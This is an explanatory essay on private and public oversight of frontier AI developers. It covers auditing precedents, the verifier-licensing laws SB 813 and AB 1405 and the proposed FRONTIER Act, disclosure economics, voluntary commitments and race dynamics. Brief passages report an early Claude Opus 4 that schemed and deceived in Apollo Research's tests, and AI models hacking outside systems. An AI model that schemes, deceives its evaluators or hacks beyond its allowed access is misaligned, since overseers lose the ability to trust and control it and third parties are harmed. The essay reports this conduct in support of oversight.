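American accounting firms used to review one another. Around the time the energy company Enron collapsed in late 2001, reviewers from Deloitte gave a clean report to Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen. WorldCom, another Andersen client, went bankrupt in July 2002. Congress responded that month with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a body outside the profession, to inspect auditors.

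The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, appoints the five members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and approves its budget, which comes from compulsory fees on public companies and brokers. Each year the board inspects firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Inspectors choose which audits to examine, read the auditor's working papers and question the staff who did the audits. The board can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies.

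According to the board's staff, 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 had at least one serious deficiency, meaning the auditor had signed an opinion without enough evidence for it. In 2024 the rate fell to 39% overall, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest firms.

These rates probably overstate the problem, because inspectors favor risky audits, and a deficiency doesn't mean the company's accounts were wrong. Yet financial auditors still often sign off on audits too early, despite detailed standards, long experience and two decades of inspections. AI evaluators have none of these advantages, and nobody tracks how often their work is deficient.

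KPMG hired former staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. It then went back over its work on those audits, and in 2019 it paid the SEC $50 million over this and other misconduct. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the provision was removed in the Senate.

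An AI version of the PCAOB would have far fewer audits to inspect, perhaps a dozen a year, so it could recheck every one, which the PCAOB cannot do. But a dozen audits are too few to estimate the deficiency rate precisely. If 3 of 12 were deficient, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 57%. The board would also have to hire inspectors from the same few hundred specialists who do the evaluations.

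In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) welcomes the FRONTIER Act but warns that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of events. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR made a similar case for keeping records.

### Who decides how much risk the public bears

METR didn't need anyone's permission to estimate how much Anthropic's research had sped up, and its estimate only had to be right. But an overseer that declares a model safe enough to release is also deciding what dangers other people should live with, and expertise alone doesn't give it the right to do that.

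Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules and that companies lack the democratic authority to choose society's values. They want government to set the goals and to license private experts who check whether companies meet them. In their view, delegating oversight to a private body is legitimate because the government can grant and withdraw its license.

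They point to American stockbrokers. A private organization, FINRA, regulates thousands of brokerage firms, but the SEC supervises FINRA.

Hadfield calls her version of the idea *regulatory markets*. In 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, proposed a voluntary version called *private governance*. The nonprofit Fathom, which Freedman runs, turned Ball's version into model legislation, according to the Institute for Law and AI. Fathom now calls the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

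| | Regulatory markets (Hadfield) | Private governance (Ball) | Fathom's original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Government sets the outcomes | Private bodies write standards under government oversight | Private bodies apply best practices for preventing injury and damage |
| Who licenses | Government | Government | A state's attorney general |
| Who verifies | Competing private regulators that companies must hire | A private body that the company chooses to join | A private body that the company chooses to join |
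| What the company gains | A choice of regulator | Protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse | A legal defense if its product injures someone |

Fathom's proposal would have withdrawn the defense from a company that acted recklessly or deceitfully, and let the attorney general revoke a negligent verifier's license. Fathom's later descriptions are closer to Hadfield's because government sets the outcomes, but companies still choose whether to take part.

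Government can also set the goal so loosely that the verifier makes the value judgment. The FRONTIER Act's standard is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Each verifier would propose its own measures in a plan for the government to approve.

Suppose a model would save 200 lives a year through better medicine but has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of helping to cause a disaster that kills 100,000 people. The expected death toll is 100 a year, so a verifier that compared expected deaths with lives saved would pass the model. A verifier that gave extra weight to disasters, or to people who never agreed to the risk, might reject it. Both could claim to be applying the bill's definition, and the developer would choose which one to hire.

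Detailed regulations could settle how much risk is acceptable. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. Engineers still estimate the risk, and they can get it wrong, but they don't choose the limit.

### What legislatures have done with the idea

Governor Gavin Newsom approved California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), but without its most contentious part. The Institute for Law and AI incorrectly reported that the whole bill had failed. The original bill gave civil immunity for harm caused by certified AI, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators first weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove,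 and then dropped it.

The bill's final text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to decide who qualifies as an independent verification organization (IVO) and how to suspend or remove one. The grounds for removal it is to consider include conflicts of interest, misleading applications and poor cybersecurity. IVOs may charge the companies they assess market-rate fees, but not fees that depend on the result. Companies don't have to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

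Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. From January 2029, auditors must register before selling certain AI audits in California. Among other duties, they must not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version also barred them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit, but under the final law they can apply as soon as the audit ends.

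The register may also leave out the evaluators who matter most for frontier AI. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, a study such as METR's on research acceleration would not count as a covered audit.

Other legislatures have mostly moved more slowly:

| Measure | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
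|---|---|---|
| SB 813, California | Lets qualified verifiers seek state designation | Law; takes effect in January 2027 |
| AB 1405, California | Registers AI auditors and investigates complaints | Law; register due by January 2029 |
| Connecticut's pilot | Approves up to five verifiers | Law; due to start in July 2027 |
| Virginia's study | Examines whether to license verifiers | Law; report was due on 1 November 2026 |
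| Great American AI Act | Sets broad federal rules for AI | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Makes the largest developers hire licensed verifiers | Bill in the House; not law |

Connecticut's pilot will last four years and let companies earn seals of approval, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) sets aside $25,000 for that state's study.

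US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced one part of their Great American AI Act draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in committee in September. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of the 11 AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer had reached the floor by 17 September. If Congress doesn't pass the FRONTIER Act before its term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

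The FRONTIER Act would change private oversight far more than the state laws. It would cover developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, who would report at least every six months. The government would receive each report when the developer did, so the developer could not negotiate over a private draft first. The public would get a redacted version within 30 days, and the Under Secretary could review whether the redactions went too far.

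The bill also allows some inspection of verifiers. They must keep their files for five years, and the Under Secretary can demand those files or order a new assessment to check the findings. But the verification rules do not require regular inspections of verifiers like those the PCAOB must conduct of auditors. A developer that disagrees with a verifier has 14 days to explain what it will do about the recommendations. The verifier then judges that answer, and the verification rules provide no appeal to anyone else.

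All these measures add public law to private checking. Companies in California can still refuse an audit, but the state will decide who may call themselves a designated verifier. The FRONTIER Act would not let the largest companies refuse. The voluntary arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic have neither state-designated verifiers nor mandatory audits, so they can't derive legitimacy from a licensing system that doesn't yet exist.

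### Whether competing verifiers would lower their standards

Fathom expects competition between verifiers to produce "a race to the top on evaluations," according to its account of a February 2026 workshop, *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*. But the verifiers' customers are the developers, and Standard & Poor's gave more generous ratings once bond issuers became its customers.

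Fathom replies that the FRONTIER Act holds every verifier to one public standard and lets the government revoke a verifier's license when its work proves inadequate in practice. This could work well for common failures. If certified chatbots kept telling patients the wrong dose, the verifier's poor record would be clear within months.

Judging verifiers by their results would work much less well for catastrophes than for more frequent harms. Suppose the models approved by a lax verifier have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, compared with 0.1% for a strict verifier. After five years, the lax verifier has a 95% chance of a clean record, and the strict one has a 99.5% chance. A regulator that waited for results could hardly tell them apart, so it would have to read the verifiers' files and repeat some of their tests.

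The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary revoke a verifier's license because a developer's safeguards are inadequate, even before anyone is hurt. The verifier could keep its license by showing that it found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule is sensible, but it gives verifiers a reason to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, and a long list could make the serious ones easy to miss.

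Revocation is also hard to threaten when there are few verifiers. Arthur Andersen's collapse reduced the large American accounting firms from five to four. In 2005 prosecutors chose not to put KPMG on trial over illegal tax shelters, and many observers thought this was because they feared leaving only three. Connecticut will allow only five verifiers and may not find that many. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the big audit firms already have much of the necessary expertise. But participants at Fathom's own workshop said that demand was still too weak to support a large market.

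Publicity could make it harder for AI companies to shop for a lenient verifier. American public companies must announce when they change auditors and disclose recent disagreements with the former auditor. AI companies could promise to do the same without waiting for a law.

### Whether voluntary oversight delays binding law

Hadfield and Freedman warn that self-regulation can weaken support for binding rules by making companies look accountable when they aren't. Online privacy is a discouraging precedent. Congress passed no comprehensive privacy law in the 25 years after the Federal Trade Commission endorsed seals such as TRUSTe's. The seals don't fully explain this, since members of Congress also disagreed about issues such as whether a federal law should override state laws.

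Voluntary practice can also prepare the way for law. Several AI companies had published safety frameworks before SB 53 required large developers to publish and follow them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's new laws were a first step toward a system where more audits are required or expected. A state can't sensibly require audits if nobody knows who is qualified to do them.

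In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed the two bills on OpenAI's behalf the day Newsom signed them, and called for mandatory national safety requirements. He wrote that industry standards would complement federal safeguards, not replace them, and that OpenAI now supported some state bills it had previously declined to endorse. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that voluntary oversight makes companies fight regulation, because the post doesn't endorse any particular bill in Congress.

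So far, voluntary promises and binding laws have increased at the same time. Connecticut, Illinois and California all passed laws on outside checks in 2026, the same year that companies let in embedded evaluators and signed the White House Accord. Public alarm about AI agents hacking other companies probably encouraged both, so it is unclear how much law there would have been without the promises.

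The original SB 813 would have displaced law more directly, by barring an injured person's claim if a private body had certified the product. Hadfield and Freedman describe a milder Ohio bill, under which courts would presume that a verified developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. That may be a fair reward for passing a demanding test, but if the test is lax, the injured person has a harder case to prove and gets nothing in return.

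## What makes a company accept oversight and act on it

No law made Anthropic give desks to six METR staff, and OpenAI could have turned Apollo Research away. According to a well-known explanation in economics, a company might voluntarily let outsiders look for its faults because, if it refuses, customers may assume its faults are worse than they are.

### Why silence can be expensive

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller whose boxes each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may withhold the number of apples in a box but may not lie about it. If the seller labels a box "at least six", a sensible customer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. By the same reasoning, the customer concludes that a box with no label is empty.

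The argument also works for a market with many companies. Suppose their safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, customers pay more for safer products, and any company can prove its score for free. If no company discloses its score, customers assume that each one scores the average, 50. Every company above 50 then gains by proving its score. The remaining companies score between 0 and 50, so customers assume 25, and every company above 25 discloses. The assumed score falls to 12.5, then to about 6, until only the least safe company has no reason to disclose. Economists call this *unraveling*. If it worked for AI, a company that refused an audit would look like the most dangerous one on the market, and no law would be necessary.

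Even a modest cost stops the process early. Suppose an audit costs a company as much as 10 points of safety are worth to it. A company that scores 20 would be left with the equivalent of 10 after paying for the audit. Customers already assume 10 for silent companies, the average of those between 0 and 20, so it gains nothing by disclosing, and companies below 20 would lose by it. In general, if disclosure costs *c* and companies below *t* stay silent, then

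*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*

Doubling the cost to 20 points would keep every company below 40 silent.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of this research, lists eight conditions for the basic argument to hold. Frontier AI meets few of them.

| Condition | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|
| Quality is a single, well-defined scale | No. A model may refuse to help build weapons and still give bad medical advice |
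| Sellers know their own quality | Only partly. OpenAI took days to connect its own models with the Hugging Face break-in |
| Disclosure is free | No. Audits take money and staff time, and secrets may leak |
| Sellers don't react strategically to one another | No. A few large companies watch each other closely |
| Customers will pay for any improvement | Doubtful, especially when the improvement protects strangers |
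| Customers all want the same thing | No. A hospital and a game studio worry about different failures |
| Customers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful |
| Customers know how quality varies across the market | No. Nobody has comparable safety scores for every company |

The argument also assumes that customers can easily check what a seller tells them. They can't do this for a frontier model, but an independent evaluator could do it for them, which gives an honest company a good reason to want one.

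Checking that a company has told customers everything is harder. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, admits that his main model makes an extreme assumption, that the buyer can detect when the seller is hiding something. He also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The seller then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst fact reported. If a reader of safety reports reasoned this way and knew that a company had run 50 tests and published 10, they would assume the other 40 went no better than the worst of the 10. But companies often don't publish how many tests they ran.

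People are less suspicious of withheld information than they should be. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) describes an experiment in which 422 people played a game. One player saw a secret number and either revealed it truthfully or hid it, and the other then guessed the number. The first player earned more from a high guess, and the second earned more from an accurate one. When players hid the number, their partners guessed too high, and kept doing so through 45 rounds. Guessers became more skeptical only if they learned the hidden number after every round. Telling them how often players hid each number didn't help.

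Buyers of AI get even less feedback, since a hospital may never learn what an unpublished test found. In the example with free disclosure, suppose half of customers assume that a silent company scores 50, while the other half reason correctly. Companies scoring below 33 then stay silent, because the trusting customers value a silent company at 50 and the skeptical ones at about 17, for an average of 33.

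### What happened when restaurants posted their grades

Restaurants provide some of the best-known evidence on voluntary and compulsory disclosure. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving every restaurant a grade card after its hygiene inspection, with an A for a score of 90 or more. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card at once. Other cities did so later, and in the meantime owners could decide for themselves. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared the two arrangements:

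| Change after the cards arrived | Compulsory display | Voluntary display |
|---|---|---|
| Average inspection score | Up 4.40 points (5.3%) | Up 3.25 points (3.9%) |
| Revenue of A-grade restaurants | Up 5.7% | Up 3.3% |

Restaurants earned more by becoming cleaner only after hygiene grade cards were introduced. Where displaying the cards was voluntary, scores improved about three-quarters as much as where it was mandatory.

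Jin and Leslie warn that owners may have expected display to become compulsory, which would weaken this result as evidence for voluntary oversight. The share of the restaurants studied that were in cities requiring display rose from less than 5% in early 1998 to 80% by the end of the year. The owners also had no choice about being inspected, whereas a frontier company can usually refuse both the inspection and the publication of its results.

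Customers seem to have misread missing cards, too. Where display was voluntary, restaurants with a B or C did about as well as those with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest customers took a missing card to mean the inspector hadn't come yet.

A later program in Maricopa County, Arizona, let restaurants choose whether to disclose their inspection grades. *Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that only 58% of inspections led to a grade posted online. Restaurants with worse results generally disclosed less, but among those with an A, the ones with better results also disclosed less. A company with an excellent reputation may see little need to disclose its results.

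Whether the Los Angeles cards made food safer is less clear. An unusual number of restaurants scored exactly 90, probably because inspectors overlooked a small violation to let them keep an A. An AI evaluator with a pass mark would face the same temptation. Jin and Leslie had also reported that compulsory display of the cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%, and officials around the world cited that figure when they introduced similar grades.

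*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the reported drop in hospital admissions from grade cards did not hold up. Southern California had a large salmonella outbreak before the cards arrived, so admissions were already falling. The original method also showed an "effect" in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion in a reply, but conceded that the drop was not significant compared with the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that the cards changed restaurants' incentives is much stronger than the evidence that they prevented illness.

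### Customers and investors

Customers have clearly encouraged makers of AI products to get certificates, but there is no known case of a frontier company admitting an evaluator because a customer made it a condition of buying. Brundage and colleagues want governments to add audits to their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defense. They also want government contracts to require explicit insurance for AI risks, but both ideas are still proposals.

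A large customer may also find it hard to stop using the best model. In April 2026, according to Transformer, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model even though the Pentagon, its parent department, had labeled the company a supply chain risk. That dispute wasn't about outside evaluation, but a government that keeps using a model despite its own security label may also keep using one that hasn't been audited. Insurers' refusal to cover frontier companies hasn't stopped those companies from selling models.

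When a company sells shares to the public, American law lets investors sue if the registration statement it filed beforehand contains a false claim or omits something important. A claim in that filing is therefore riskier for the company than the same claim in a blog post.

Anthropic's filings are the most important AI example so far. Its prospectus leaked in late September 2026. According to Basu, the company described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." This warning gives investors little help in judging whether Anthropic's safeguards are better than OpenAI's. Lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of, because investors can't easily complain about a risk that the company disclosed.

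Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November is more specific. In it, the company stated that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and not on what it had observed from current models. METR had published its study of Anthropic's acceleration five days earlier, but nothing public establishes that the study prompted the statement. Investors can at least compare what Anthropic told them with what METR found.

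Anthropic's shareholders can't do much by voting. Under the structure that the company filed on 26 October, a trust elects most of the board, and the seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (October 2026). Unhappy shareholders can still sell their shares or sue.

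Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise that much privately can go without a listing for some time. Altman's stated reason may well be sincere, but the delay also postpones the public filings that would let outsiders hold OpenAI to its statements.

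### Boards, employees and the press

Directors can demand an evaluator's full report and replace managers who ignore it. The White House Accord relies on these powers by calling for an independent board committee, but no frontier company's board is known to have overruled management because of an outside evaluator's findings.

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. This is the best-known attempt by an AI company's board to discipline its management, and evaluators had little to do with it. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The employees evidently had more power than the board, because the company could hardly operate without them, but they used it to protect Altman.

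Employees have less power when only a few of them object. Basu recounts that The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from staff months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Reporters can help by making such complaints public. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares unless they agreed not to criticize the company. Altman apologized, and within days OpenAI began releasing former employees from those agreements. This is a rare case where the link between pressure and change is fairly clear. The change also mattered for oversight, because former employees can tell evaluators and reporters what to look for.

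The press is better at exposing a simple, embarrassing fact than at judging technical work. Most readers can understand a threat to take away someone's shares, but they would find it much harder to judge whether an evaluator had tested enough versions of a model. Few reporters could find that out.

### Courts and false promises

A company can break the law by lying about whether it kept a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission's case against TRUSTe rested on this principle. In 2024 the commission accused Evolv, which sells AI weapons scanners to schools and other venues, of exaggerating what the scanners could detect. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

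That case concerned a product's performance. No American court is known to have punished a frontier developer for falsely claiming to have kept a voluntary safety commitment. The wording of many commitments would make such a case hard to win. In 2023, for example, companies promised the White House that they would "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A prosecutor would struggle to prove that a company had broken that promise. A promise to have a named evaluator test every model for at least 20 days before release would be much easier to enforce.

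Enforcement can also discourage companies from promising anything specific, since a company can't break a promise it never made. A company can also withdraw a promise it regrets, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its unilateral commitments to pause. Compulsory disclosure can similarly discourage companies from looking for problems. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that does fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found. An AI company might likewise avoid asking an evaluator a question if it feared the answer.

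### How well companies have kept their promises

The 2023 White House commitments are the best-studied voluntary promises in AI. Seven companies made them in July 2023, eight more joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and checks them against what each company had published by the end of 2024.

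The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had also had the least time. The averages hide large differences between promises:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Report uses for which it is unsuitable | 15 of 16 |
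| Test for all the dangers listed in the commitments | 2 of 16 |
| Share non-public information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Have a program to detect threats from insiders | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards companies for describing what their models can do. One would expect this from the disclosure argument, since a company gains customers by announcing that its model is good at coding but few by describing its defenses against a dishonest employee.

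The scores probably understate how many promises companies kept. Wang and colleagues counted a missing document as a failure, but only one of the eight commitments asked companies to report publicly, and secrecy was sometimes justified. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their *model weights*, the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model. Some may have had strong security that they preferred not to describe.

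Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and sound, partly because those that made neither passed automatically. All 16 got credit for joining an information-sharing forum, although Wang and colleagues weren't sure that companies shared any information about risks there. The scorers had to interpret vague promises, and the two who worked independently agreed on only 76% of their initial answers.

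The study can't show whether the promises changed anything. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading developers, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The members may have taken their promises more seriously, but they were also rich, already had large safety teams and published a lot. The commitments were also easy to escape, since the July version covered only models more powerful than any then available.

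The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a later scorecard, gave no company an overall grade above C+ in 2025. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, applied its own criteria, so the grades don't measure whether companies kept their promises. Its questionnaire is more useful here because it included direct questions about outside testing. In the published answers, xAI acknowledged that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous abilities before releasing the model in question. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it intended to share its model with independent organizations but preferred not to name them. OpenAI named five outside testers, including METR and Apollo Research. These answers are self-reported, but xAI had no obvious reason to invent an unflattering one.

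### What happens after a bad finding

The company normally learns what evaluators have found before the public does. OpenAI told the institute that evaluators could publish freely about models they tested independently after release but needed its approval to publish findings from pre-release tests. OpenAI also had the final say over what went into its *system card*, the safety report that accompanies a new model. An evaluator's warning could therefore reach the people deciding on the launch without reaching anyone who might object to it. The agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with embedded evaluators in 2026 give most of these evaluators wider rights to publish, though with redactions and sometimes delays.

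| Who | What they could do about a dangerous model | Known example |
|---|---|---|
| Company managers | Delay, restrict or withdraw it | Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to Mythos |
| Board of directors | Overrule or replace the managers | None in response to an outside evaluator |
| US government | Force a withdrawal in some circumstances | The Commerce Department and two Anthropic models, June 2026 |
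| Customers | Refuse to buy it | None that stopped a frontier release |
| Private overseer | Warn the company, and the public if its contract allows | None that stopped a frontier release |

The closest a private overseer is publicly known to have come to stopping a release was in 2025, when Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, explaining that the early version had been too willing to follow harmful instructions and that it had since largely fixed the problem. It then released a later version. Apollo's finding was useful, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it, but the company expected to change the early version anyway, and there is no public evidence that the advice delayed the launch.

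OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also went on sale after worrying results. SecureBio found that the model could help with practical virology problems at "above expert level", according to Transformer. UK AISI had been unable to verify the repaired safeguards against hacking. OpenAI released the model with safeguards and offered rewards to anyone who could bypass the ones for biology. OpenAI alone decided that these precautions were sufficient. It may have been right, since a dangerous ability behind a strong safeguard can be an acceptable risk.

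An evaluator's right to publish its warnings can change whether a company acts on them, because it makes them more expensive to ignore. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a launch by two weeks to fix a flaw would cost a company $100 million. The company thinks there is a 5% chance that the flaw will cause an accident costing it $1 billion, an expected loss of $50 million, so it launches on time. If the evaluator could publish its warning on launch day, and customers would respond by canceling contracts worth $80 million in profit, the expected cost of launching would rise to $130 million. That is more than the cost of the delay, so the company would do better to wait.

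If the company can hold the report back for six months, many of those customers will already have built their products around the model, and fewer will cancel. If the lost profit is then $40 million, the expected cost of launching falls to $90 million, and the company again launches on time. In all of these calculations, the company leaves out harm to strangers that it will never have to pay for.

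## Deploying despite risk: the arguments from competition and national advantage

Even a company that weighs harm to strangers might launch a model it considers dangerous. It could argue that if it held back, a rival would sell something similar and the strangers would be no safer. Governments make a similar argument about other countries. If the argument is right, an evaluator who warns against a launch may be giving bad advice even if every finding in the warning is correct.

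### The case for a careful leader

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) probably gives the best form of the company's argument. Many organizations can build powerful AI, so one company's absence wouldn't stop it from being built, and the danger depends heavily on how carefully the builders work. A careful company can make everyone safer by publishing safety techniques that others adopt and by setting an example that others have to match. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top".

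He gives hiring as an example. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

Another part of the argument is that revenue from deployment pays for safety researchers and the frontier models they need to study. These models are extremely expensive to build, so a company without customers would soon have no up-to-date ones to examine.

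Recent events give the argument some support, since OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to give embedded evaluators access. But OpenAI's contracts then fell short of that promise, so a rival can apparently promise to follow a good example without doing so.

Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but nobody can observe what other companies would have done without Anthropic. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it warned about and preparing to sell shares. That doesn't refute Amodei, but a company with so much to gain from staying in the race is a poor judge of whether the world needs it there.

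### When a small share of the risk is a bad excuse

A company that argues this way is judging itself by *marginal risk*, the risk its deployment adds to what would exist without it. Sometimes this is the right measure. If criminals can already download a free model that writes attack code, a second model with the same ability adds little risk. Marginal risk can also be negative. Suppose a careful company's product carries a 1% annual risk, and its customers would otherwise use a rival's product that carries a 3% annual risk. Selling the safer product lowers the annual risk by 2 percentage points.

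This measure becomes a problem when every company uses it. Suppose five companies each add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each can truthfully call its share small, because if it withdrew, the total would only fall from 10 points to 8. But the public faces all 10 points, and no company has had to justify that total.

Now suppose each company thinks the profit from deploying is worth 4 points of extra risk. Its position, measured in points, depends on what the other four do:

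| | The company deploys | The company holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Four rivals deploy | 4 − 10 = −6 | −8 |
| Four rivals hold back | 4 − 2 = +2 | 0 |

Deploying leaves a company 2 points better off whatever its rivals do, so all five deploy and each ends up at −6, though all would have preferred 0. This is a five-player version of the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which everyone's best individual choice leads to a result that everyone dislikes. Each company correctly predicts that the other four will deploy, but those four deploy because they reason the same way.

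Suppose instead that the products are interchangeable, and the whole 10-point risk comes from one dangerous ability that criminals can use as soon as any company sells it. Each company's marginal risk is then zero, because the other four would sell it anyway, so five evaluators could each correctly report that their company added nothing to the 10-point risk.

The argument from competition is sound if rivals would deploy regardless of what the company did, and if their products are at least as dangerous. The leading company has trouble meeting the second condition because nobody else yet sells a model with its newest abilities. It can only argue that someone soon will. If a rival would catch up in six months and the danger is 2 points a year, launching now adds about 1 point. An early launch may also make the rival hurry.

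### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how far competition could push AI developers to cut corners. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

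A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind losing, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* on average, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. But it also risks a disaster in races that it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

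*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If this is greater than 1, the teams choose complete safety. They are less careful when there are more teams or more enmity between them. A larger *μ* makes them more careful, because when teams differ greatly in ability, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

The next table applies the model's formulas with *μ* = 2. The ablest possible team then leads the weakest by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution. The percentages are the chance that the race ends in disaster:

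| Whose capability each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 44% | 3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 45% | 12% |

In this model, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes big risks to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay in front. At *e* = 1, a leader who is only 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

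Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but Armstrong and colleagues found that they can make it safer if teams know only their own capability and differ greatly in ability. The winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

These results depend on having only one winner. In the real market, several companies sell models of similar ability and keep releasing new ones. Their risks can therefore add up, as in the five-company example, and a company in second place can still make money. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, although a hospital might well pay more for a safer product. And the basic model gives teams no way to make an agreement and check that others are keeping it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements, joint projects and greater trust could all reduce the danger.

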